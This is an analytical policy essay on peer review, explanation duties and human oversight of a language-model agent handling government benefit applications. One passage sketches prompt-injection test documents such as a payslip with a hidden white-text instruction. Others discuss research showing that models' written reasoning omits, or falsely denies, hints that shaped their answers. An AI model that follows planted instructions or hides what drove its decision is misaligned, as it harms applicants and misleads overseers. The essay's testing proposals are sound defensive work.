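One published example is Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. International Experience Canada lets young people from partner countries work in Canada. The model sorts their applications using fixed rules based on legislation, regulations and contracts. The department did not use AI to generate these rules. The model automatically finds routine applications eligible, but an officer still checks by hand whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

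A data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the system by reading the questionnaire, an analysis of effects on different groups, the plan for quality checks, the business requirements and the rules themselves. The team had no significant concerns and described the model as highly accurate and interpretable, although the published summary gives no error rate.

The reviewers made two recommendations. The first was to state clearly who would audit the model after launch. The second concerned automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. An officer who knew that the model had found someone eligible might be less strict about the rest of the application.

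Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada responded to both. It assigned responsibility for monitoring and reporting, and it planned to draw a random sample of applications twice a week for full manual assessment. It also left the sorting rules out of the officers' manual to make officers less inclined to defer to the model. But an officer who doesn't know the rules is less likely to notice when the model misapplies one. The random sample is the better safeguard because it can expose both the model's errors and officers' carelessness.

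The review seems to have improved the project at little expense, but the public had no time to react to it before launch. The Open Government Portal lists the record's release date as 7 November 2023, the day the model went live. Reisman and colleagues had wanted a period for public comment before an agency committed itself.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for its triage of visitor visa applications includes a peer review that the National Research Council prepared in 2018, before the directive existed. The department acknowledges that this review does not cover everything the directive requires. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a third system, which sorts applications from visitors already in Canada who want to extend their stay, includes a review by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. In all three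 cases, one federal body reviewed another's system. The rules permit this, but universities and civil society groups, which are also eligible reviewers, could offer broader scrutiny.

The work permit reviewers had good reason to trust the documents, because anyone who has the complete rules of a fixed-rule system can work out what it will do with a given application, provided the software follows them. The benefits agent's behavior can't be fully worked out from its written instructions. These may include emailing applicants about missing documents, but nobody can tell from them whether the agent will accept a bank letter as proof of income, or whether it will make the same decision tomorrow.

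### Reviewing the benefits agent

A reviewer of the benefits agent would first need to use the same language model version, settings and instructions that the department plans to launch. Testing a public chatbot from the same vendor would not be enough, because the vendor may run a different version or add its own instructions.

The reviewer would also need a list of the agent's tools and what each one permits. The department may intend the email tool only for writing to applicants, but if the software accepts any address, a hidden instruction could make the agent send a medical file to a stranger. A document review is well suited to checking permissions, since the reviewer could find this flaw in the source code.

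To learn how the agent behaves, the reviewer has to look at complete runs. Suppose the reviewer runs the agent ten times on each of 300 old applications to see how much the results vary. That makes 3,000 runs and 120,000 tool calls, of which 9,000 would change a record or send something. The department would have to provide a test copy with duplicate records and a dummy mailbox so that the agent doesn't change real records or write to real applicants. At ten minutes per log, reading all 3,000 would take 500 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. In practice the reviewer would use software to find applications that the agent handled differently from one run to the next, and would read those runs along with a random sample of the rest.

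Old applications contain few attacks, so the reviewer would also have to write some. These could include a payslip with an instruction in white text, a letter made to look like a message from the department, or a file name containing an instruction to skip a check. The agent should refuse to follow the instruction, process the rest of the application correctly, and flag the document for an officer.

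Finally, someone has to repeat the tests. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review Report Template* has a space for one model version. Departments have to keep the questionnaire up to date, but the Government's guide covers a single review before production and sets no date for another. If the vendor replaces the model a month after launch, the published review describes a system that is no longer in use.

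Because a full review after every change would be impractical, the department could keep the 300 applications and the hostile documents, rerun the tests whenever it changed the model, a tool or the instructions, and send the reviewer only the results that differ. The reviewer should hold back some of the test files so that the project team cannot tune the agent to pass them.

*AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the advocacy group AIGS Canada, goes further by calling for continuous monitoring of advanced AI in federal institutions and for mandatory safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group modelled its proposal on nuclear power and aviation. These requirements would be a heavy burden for an agent that only drafts letters, but easier to justify for one that stops payments.

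### Why published benchmarks are little help

The reviewer would have much less work if someone had already tested similar agents on similar tasks. AI developers publish many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmarks that would suit a government.

The criteria come from seven theories of public administration, automation and the adoption of technology. A suitable benchmark has to be process-based, meaning that later tasks depend on earlier ones. For the benefits agent, that would mean testing whether a misread payslip leads to a wrong recommendation and then to a wrong letter. The tasks must be realistic, and they must either occur in the public sector or fall under the same requirements as tasks that do. The benchmark also has to report what the system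 costs to run and a measure of fairness between groups, such as whether the agent handles applications in French as well as it handles those in English.

Rystrøm and colleagues searched a large preprint server and the proceedings of major AI conferences for papers about language models, agents and benchmarks. They found 1,304 papers by one count in the study and 1,312 by another. They used gpt-oss-120b, a language model with publicly available weights, to screen and label the papers. To check the model's labelling, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each, and revised their definitions over three rounds. The table compares the two sets of labels for those 54 papers using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 100 per cent when they always agree.

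| Criterion | Met, according to people | Met, according to the model | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 8.8% | 27.3% | 29.2% |
| Realistic | 46.9% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
| Specific to the public sector | 23.5% | 15.2% | 79.3% |
| Reports cost | 8.1% | 6.1% | 100% |
| Reports fairness | 8.8% | 9.1% | 78.5% |

The researchers chose the sample to include papers of every kind, so these percentages do not describe the whole literature. In the full analysis, 20.7 per cent of papers reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and 77.6 per cent reported neither. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector, and no benchmark met all the criteria. The eight covered areas such as courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits.

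The labelling was imperfect, especially for process-based benchmarks. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this hardly threatens their conclusion because the model generally marked criteria as met more often than they did. In the sample, this was true of three of the five criteria, though only barely of fairness. The model marked cost and public-sector relevance as met less often, so it could have missed a few suitable papers. A stronger defence is that a complete benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness. Only one paper did, and the model agreed well with the human labellers on those two criteria.

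The study dates from January 2026, and someone may have published a suitable benchmark since, but even that might not be enough for the reviewer. Rystrøm and colleagues considered robustness, including resistance to small changes in the input, important but left it out of their criteria because papers defined it in too many ways. A benchmark could therefore meet all their criteria without showing whether an agent treats the same application consistently. Public benchmarks also can't test the department's own combination of model, tools and instructions.

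### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI companies have had much better access than the Canadian guide provides for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which four companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, as well as a version without safeguards and the raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

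Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements for evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

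A Canadian reviewer is guaranteed less access than METR had to the companies' models, and has little control over publication, since the department publishes the report and can replace it with a summary. But Canada's review is compulsory for departments under the directive, while the companies choose whether to invite outside evaluators. The purpose is much the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to check the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

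The evaluators also have a different job, which is to study what a company's models can do and whether they might cause serious harm. They do not examine whether the benefits agent's email tool accepts any address. A department could use their published findings about the underlying model and spend its own review on the tools, permissions and instructions it has added. It would have to negotiate with the vendor for anything else it needs, and it has the most leverage before it signs a contract. The contract could give the peer reviewer a test copy of the exact model, advance notice of new versions and, if the vendor agrees, the raw reasoning.

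### The value of reading the documents

The existing review is still useful. One expert working for a few months can find a wrong impact level, a missing privacy assessment or a monitoring plan that nobody is responsible for. These ordinary faults can do as much damage in an agent as in a spreadsheet. A fault in the questionnaire is especially easy to fix at this stage because the department has not yet launched anything. Requiring thousands of test runs for every system at Level II would waste money on simple ones like the work permit model.

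Documents are good evidence of what an agent cannot do, but much weaker evidence of how it will use the powers it has. If the code gives the benefits agent no payment tool and the payment system rejects its credentials, the reviewer can be fairly confident that it will not pay anyone directly, whatever the language model outputs. The reviewer can also confirm from the documents that the agent is able to email applicants, but has to watch it work to find out whether it writes to the right people and asks for the right documents.

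The simplest improvement would be to require test runs when a system can change records or contact people without prior approval. The work permit model would need an extra check only if its automatic eligibility findings counted as changes to a record, and that check would be short for fixed rules. The benefits agent would need the full set of runs. The reviewer could then report how many runs the agent completed correctly, how often its results changed between runs, and which attacks succeeded. The assistant deputy minister would have this information before deciding whether to launch.

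## Explaining an agent's decision to the person refused

Peer review ends before the benefits agent handles a real application. Once the agent is running, the people it affects need a way to find out whether its decision about them was right.

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit for people in financial hardship. Under the program's rules, officers must consider income, children and rent. She earns $2,300 a month, has one child and pays $900 in rent. Her bank statement also shows a $400 transfer from her brother. A language model agent counts the transfer as income, recommends refusal on the ground that $2,700 a month is enough, and drafts the letter. An officer reads the agent's summary, agrees and sends the letter.

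### Canada's two explanations

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to publish a general explanation and, at higher impact levels, to also give an individual explanation to anyone they deny a benefit or service. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found this approach lacking because it was unclear what a "meaningful explanation" was.

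The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft of November 2024 requires the general explanation to cover the system's role in the decision, the data it uses and their source, the criteria it applies, the results of any reviews or audits, and the main factors behind a decision. The version now in force may differ. For the benefits agent, the department can meet most of these requirements by describing the agent's job, listing the databases it may open, publishing its written instructions and linking to the peer review.

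The individual explanation is harder. The draft requires one from Level II upwards, so the woman would receive one whether the benefits agent was at Level II or Level III. She must be given "the reason or justification" for the decision. Under the draft, this involves a clear description of how the system reached its output, including how officers used the output and the principal factors that led to it, such as "the decision tree, scoring or weights of certain factors". A department can describe how its officers used an output whatever the technology, but the draft's examples of factors all come from scoring models and hand-coded rules.

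### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading European Union case on explanations began when an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

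The full judgment, available on the free online law library BAILII, shows how little the company's answer had helped her. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, although its assessment had rated her unable to pay the €10. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

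The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, even if the calculation was complex. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for a profile like hers, the company could tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

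For an agent, the words "actually applied" are the hardest part to satisfy. The department couldn't comply by sending the woman a plausible account of how the agent might have reached its recommendation. It couldn't send her a log of 40 tool calls either, because the Court rejected that kind of step-by-step description.

The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply to the woman even though an officer signed her letter. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. An agent's recommendation could also count as an automated decision, depending on whether the officer truly decides.

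### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover the person refused even if an officer makes the decision. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the act with this year's amendments marked, has the full text.

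The article imposes a lighter duty than the one in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The department could meet this duty by telling the woman that an AI system had summarised her file and recommended refusal, that an officer had agreed, and that the main element was an income of $2,700. The article does not clearly require the department to say why the agent counted her brother's money.

It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), a law firm's comment on a €492,000 fine, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as access to essential services. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New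 Rules* gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The postponement covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. A public authority could therefore argue that no system is high-risk yet, so the right does not yet apply to any. It is hard to predict whether a court would accept this.

### Explaining a score with three factors

All these duties are easy to meet for a simple scoring model. Suppose the department had used one that starts everyone at 80 points, subtracts 2 for every $100 of monthly income, adds 10 for each child and adds 3 for every $100 of rent. Applicants need 65 points.

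| Factor | The department's figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 80 |
| Monthly income | $2,700 | −54 |
| Children | 1 | +10 |
| Monthly rent | $900 | +27 |
| **Total** | | **63** |

The department can publish the weights as its general explanation and send the woman this table as her individual one. To satisfy the Court of Justice, it would add in plain words that she would have reached 65 points with an income of $2,600 or less. For Article 86, it would say that the officer relied on the score and that income was the main element.

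The explanation is useful to her because she can act on it. She earns $2,300, so she sees at once that $2,700 is wrong, works out where the extra $400 came from, and appeals. With the correct income she has 71 points.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025), a biomedical ethicist at Monash University, contrasts interpretable models, such as decision trees, with language models. People can trace a decision tree's steps from the applicant's income to the result, but they can explain a language model's output only with methods that approximate, from the outside, how the model reached it. Douglas concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only for models that people can interpret, and that governments should limit fully automated decisions to such models.

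The benefits agent has no factor weights to put in the table. Its language model contains billions of weights, but none stands for income or rent. The agent's inputs also vary, because it chooses which files to open. A department that took the Canadian draft's phrase "weights of certain factors" literally would find either billions of meaningless numbers or no weights at all.

The Court's suggestion about changed data works better because it doesn't depend on what is inside the model. The department could run the agent on the woman's file 20 times as it stands and 20 times without the transfer. If the agent recommended refusal 18 times with the transfer and twice without it, the department could tell her that her brother's money had probably made the difference. Douglas distrusts this kind of approximation, but it would tell her what to contest, so Douglas's conclusion seems too strong.

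Testing five possible changes as well as the original file, however, takes 120 runs, or 4,800 tool calls. If the department refused 200 people a day, it would need 960,000 calls a day for explanations alone, 24 times what the agent makes in its ordinary work. The department could realistically rerun files for appeals, but not for every refusal letter. Someone also has to guess which changes to test. With only three factors, one can test them all, but a case file may contain hundreds of details that could have mattered.

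### Reasons, causes and records

Suppose the woman's file also contains a note from an earlier claim, in which an officer suspected her of undeclared work. The agent opened this note before her bank statement. There are now several true answers to why the department refused her, and the explanation duties tend not to distinguish between them.

The legal reasons are the facts and rules that justify the decision. In her case, they are that her income is $2,700, that this is enough for a parent with one child and a rent of $900, and that she is therefore not in financial hardship. An appeal body can check these reasons without knowing that a computer was involved. It would ask whether a gift from a brother counts as income under the program's rules. If it doesn't, the refusal is wrong however the agent reached it.

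The causes are whatever made the model produce this recommendation. For instance, it might have treated the transfer as a gift if it had not first read about undeclared work. The legal reasons would look the same whether or not that earlier reading affected the recommendation.

The record is the log of what the agent did. It might show that the agent opened the old note at step 9 and the bank statement at step 12, and saved its recommendation at step 38. This proves that the model had read the note, but not that the note affected its recommendation. The record can also rule out some causes, because nothing in a folder the agent never opened could have influenced it directly.

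The Canadian draft merges reasons and causes when it says that informing someone of the justification "involves" describing how the system came to its output. With the three-factor model this does little harm, because the 54 points the woman lost for income are both the cause of her low score and the department's reason for refusing her. With an agent, a department could give good legal reasons without knowing what caused the recommendation.

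For most appeals, the applicant needs the legal reasons for the refusal. What caused the agent to refuse matters when the complaint is about unequal treatment. If the agent were more suspicious of transfers when an applicant had a foreign surname, each refusal letter could still give a lawful reason, and no applicant could discover the pattern from their own letter.

### Whether the agent's written reasoning is an explanation

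Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. The benefits agent might write that the statement shows $2,700 in deposits, that the brother's transfer looks like regular support, and that the total is enough to live on. An agency might be tempted to attach this reasoning to the refusal letter because it is specific to the woman, anyone can read it, and it costs nothing extra.

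An agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its decision. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and they often test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The old note in the woman's file would work much like a hint.

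The best-known experiment of this kind is by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Averaged over six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. The rate was lower in many settings, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as less than 20 per cent. If the note had changed the recommendation in 100 files, and the agent mentioned it as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used, the reasoning would omit the note in 75 of them.

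Those models are old and the questions came from exams, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen in a benefits office in late 2026. The problem has not gone away, though. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models denied having seen a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers. In a refusal letter, a false denial would be worse than an omission, because it could persuade an applicant to drop a justified complaint.

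*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier, more encouraging work on three models trained to reason at length: QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning was substantially more faithful than that of models without this training. But the researchers tested only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and used only one set of exam questions. Other work the paper reviews found that reasoning was also frequently unfaithful in natural settings, where nobody had planted a hint.

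A department would also have to decide which text to attach. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how open-weight models' written reasoning diverges from their final answers. An influence that appears in the reasoning may be missing from the answer, which includes the draft letter. Vendors may not give a department the raw reasoning.

Other experiments change or remove the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. A researcher can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer with filler as with its own reasoning, it probably didn't need the reasoning. If it gives the same answer after a researcher inserts a serious mistake, the written steps did not produce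 the answer.

The benefits agent could be tested in the same way. A tester could change "$2,700" to "$1,700" in the middle of the reasoning and let the agent continue. If it still recommended refusal without noticing the discrepancy, its recommendation would not depend on the sum given in the letter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used this method and found that the difficulty of the task affects how much the answer depends on the written steps. The department would therefore need to test the agent on its own files, and couldn't rely on results from hard science questions to show how it reads bank statements.

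Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR argued in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model has to write out its steps when a task is too complex for it to solve otherwise. Using a simple hint takes no working out, so a model's failure to mention one proves little about its written reasoning on more complex tasks. This is a fair criticism of the hint experiments, but it is less reassuring for the person refused, because an old note that makes a model slightly more suspicious is also a simple influence and may go unmentioned.

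Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also noted that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A department that upgraded to a more capable model could therefore get worse explanations even if the recommendations improved.

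Written reasoning is still worth keeping as evidence. If the agent wrote that the old note made the transfer look suspicious, an investigator would have a strong lead, but they would learn very little if it didn't mention the note. The department should store the text for appeals and audits, but not present it to applicants as the explanation for their refusal.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find the causes of a decision directly, by studying the numbers that pass through a neural network as it works. Lindsey's update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, has changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components that people could interpret and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on research that could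 help with safety within about 18 months.

Some of the narrower work, such as translating a model's internal activity into readable text, is succeeding, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The team also investigates incidents in which a model misbehaved, and Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its context drove its decision. The woman would want to know something very similar about the old note. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they are a weak basis for telling someone why the government refused them money.

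Interpretability methods also need access to the model's internal activity, so a department could use them itself only on a model whose weights it had downloaded, and only if it could find the specialists. Even then, it could investigate one serious incident this way, but not 200 refusals a day. For now, interpretability could help a department or its vendor investigate a suspected pattern, such as harsher treatment of people with certain surnames, but it can't supply the individual explanations that the law requires.

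### Reasons the officer writes

A department might reply that none of this matters, because an officer makes the decision and can write reasons from the file and the log. This reply has considerable merit. Nobody expects officers to describe what happened in their brains, and people are also influenced by things they don't mention. A tired officer might have read the old note and become suspicious without realising it. The law accepts written reasons from such officers, and it would be odd to demand a complete causal account only when a machine has helped.

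An officer's written reasons explain a refusal if the officer actually worked through the case, even if the agent had recommended the same thing. Suppose the officer opens an applicant's bank statement, notices that $400 came from her brother, looks up how the program treats gifts, and decides that the rules count regular support as income. The officer would have granted the benefit if the rules had said otherwise. These considerations settled the matter, so reasons that state them explain the refusal.

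The officer in the example read only the summary. If it gave the applicant's income as $2,700 without mentioning the brother, the officer could write sincere, well-organised reasons without knowing that the income was in dispute, because the agent would already have settled the point. An officer who starts from the recommendation and searches the file for facts to support it is also justifying a conclusion already reached, however carefully they cite the documents. In both cases the letter may state a lawful reason, but it doesn't describe how the department came to refuse the applicant.

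The letter alone won't show whether the officer's reasons are independent of the agent's. A log might show this if it recorded which documents the officer opened and whether the officer wrote the reasons before or after seeing the recommendation. Reasons that match the agent's draft almost word for word are a bad sign, though not proof, since a careful officer may have found nothing to correct. The Canadian draft would also require departments to record when people override a system. If nobody in an office ever overrides it, the office should doubt that its officers' reasons are independent.

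The department can test more directly whether the agent's recommendation influences officers. It could take 100 files that officers refused after seeing the recommendation and give them to other officers without it. Suppose these officers grant 30 of them, and two officers working unaided normally disagree about 10 files in 100. Ordinary disagreement would then account for about 10 of the 30, and the recommendation probably caused the other 20 refusals. The refusal letters for those 20 would all have contained reasons that looked like the officer's own.

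If an officer needs 15 minutes to read the source documents and write independent reasons, 200 refusals would take 50 hours, a full working day for about seven people. Doing the same for all 1,000 applications would take 250 hours and cancel much of the saving expected from the agent. Concentrating on refusals is sensible because Canada requires an individual explanation only when a department denies something or takes regulatory action.

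A good letter to the woman would be short. It would say that the department counted $2,700 as her income, that this included $400 from her brother, that an AI system had read her file and recommended refusal, and that an officer had checked the bank statement and agreed. It would add, if true, that the officer would have granted the benefit had the $400 not been counted, and it would explain how to appeal. If the officer had read only the summary, the letter should say so, because the Canadian draft requires the department to state how officers used the output.

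She still would not know whether the old note had influenced the agent, because the officer's reasons can't show that. To find out, the department would have to run her file again several times without the note. It could do this only if it had kept the file as it stood that day and still had access to the same version of the model.

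## Requiring a human to make the final decision

Whether the woman's refusal letter is honest depends on what the officer did before signing it. Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom all rely on such an officer to some degree. Their rules assume that a person who sees a machine's advice, and has the power to reject it, will notice when it is wrong. That is difficult even when the advice is a single score. The benefits agent's recommendation rests on 40 tool calls, so the department also has to decide how many of them anyone will look at.

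### Canada's two requirements

At Levels III and IV, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision and bars departments from deciding a case "without having specific human intervention points during the decision-making process". The second requirement matters more for an agent. The benefits agent emails the applicant and changes the status of her case before anyone makes a final decision, so an officer who only signs at the end cannot prevent either action.

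The text does not specify how many intervention points a process needs, where to put them or what the person should examine there. A department could put one between the recommendation and the letter and consider the requirement met. Officers must complete training courses at Level III. At Level IV the courses recur, and the department needs a way to verify attendance. Neither the intervention points nor the final human decision is required while the benefits agent stays at Level II.

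A Canadian department can't avoid its other duties by adding an officer, because the directive also covers partial automation. But in the EU, adding a person can mean that the main rule doesn't apply to a decision.

### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person by purely automated means, unless it needs the decision for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) confirmed in *Better decision-making with AI* (July 2025) that the article doesn't apply if someone intervenes in a meaningful way. Organisations therefore have a strong incentive to put a person at the end of the process, even if that person does very little.

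In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a human make the final one. Its SCHUFA ruling treats a credit score as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, both companies might avoid the rules, SCHUFA by arguing that it only supplied a number and the lender by arguing that its own staff had decided.

Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, examines the ruling together with decisions by national courts and regulators. The ruling settled that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The national decisions suggest that human review is not enough to avoid the prohibition when reviewers have no criteria for interpreting an output or no authority to depart from it. Mike also argues that several automated steps may together count as a decision, even if none would alone.

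This last argument fits agents well. The benefits agent opens the old note about undeclared work, counts the brother's transfer as income and leaves the transfer out of its summary. None of these steps is a refusal, but together they may leave the officer with nothing to decide. The idea that steps add up is Mike's own development of the case law, and a court might not accept it. Even so, looking for one decisive score would be a poor way to find out who decided the woman's case.

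An organisation may also have to prove that its staff really intervene. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, responded to a regulator's three concerns about its automated selection of cases. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority had not been able to demonstrate it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, says that an Austrian court assessing human intervention gave weight to training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping and discussion of the outcome with the person concerned.

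### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK has removed much of the incentive to involve a person before the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A public body may now fully automate significant decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. Restrictions like those in Article 22 now apply mainly to "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. Shoosmiths concludes that people will remain important for reviewing decisions afterwards, but that organisations will not necessarily have to involve them earlier.

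The stricter rules apply even when a decision rests only partly on special category data, according to draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). This is easy to apply to the model with three factors, since income, children and rent are not special category data. But if the woman's file also contained a letter from her doctor, and the agent opened it while looking for proof of income, the department would have trouble showing that her health played no part in the recommendation. It could block the agent's access to medical documents or treat every decision as subject to the stricter rules.

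The safeguards give people the right to receive information about an automated decision, put their side, contest it and obtain human intervention. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "intervention" to mean a review that someone asks for after an automated decision, and "involvement" to mean a person's part in making the original decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. The reviewer should see all the data the system used, along with any new evidence from the applicant.

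A department saves a lot of work if its officers review refusals only when people ask, instead of checking every refusal in advance. Suppose it refuses 200 people a day and 20 of them ask for a review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 5 hours, whereas checking all 200 refusals in advance would take 50. The department saves this time because no officer opens the other 180 files, including those of people who were wrongly refused and didn't know they had grounds to complain.

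### What counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO's draft sets five criteria for human review. The reviewer should consider the decision while the review can still change the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. Organisations should apply these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain fully automated. It is also not enough that a person designed the system or typed in the data.

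The last of the five criteria is too narrow for an agent, because an officer could look at every document the agent used and still miss the one it should have used. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation draft of the Dutch guidance, has a better test, which is whether reviewers can consider everything relevant to the decision, including information the algorithm never processed. For example, a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for arriving late may have been at the dentist. An officer who can open the woman's whole file, or phone her about the $400, meets this test more easily than one who sees only the agent's summary.

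The Dutch authority also warns that people tend to latch on to whatever information they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how they read everything after it. Much of the draft's advice on presentation concerns scores, such as avoiding red for a high risk score. During the consultation, organisations asked how to handle other outputs, including text, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. A department can display a score in a neutral colour, but it can't make a summary neutral in the same way, because the summary has already left things out.

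Officers also need to be free to disagree with the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could correct the category, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely made corrections. Recording overrides, as the Secretariat's 2024 draft proposes, could also discourage staff in a Canadian department from making them, unless the department also asks some staff to explain why they agreed with the system.

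*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, adds a condition that the ICO's list lacks. Reviewers need "fitting intentions", meaning that they are actually trying to prevent harm. Those intentions depend largely on how reviewers are managed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices and had the authority and understanding to stop wrongful ones, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review.

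### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

The experimental evidence is discouraging, though most of it comes from outside government. The EDPS describes a recent study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some made decisions without AI recommendations, and others received them from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair system more than the unfair one, as there should have been if human review worked as the law assumes. The participants also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether those interests were stated or only implied.

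Wrong recommendations can mislead experts too. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of both beginners and experienced radiologists fell significantly. This happened even though they had the mammogram in front of them, while an officer reading the benefits agent's summary may not have the bank statement open.

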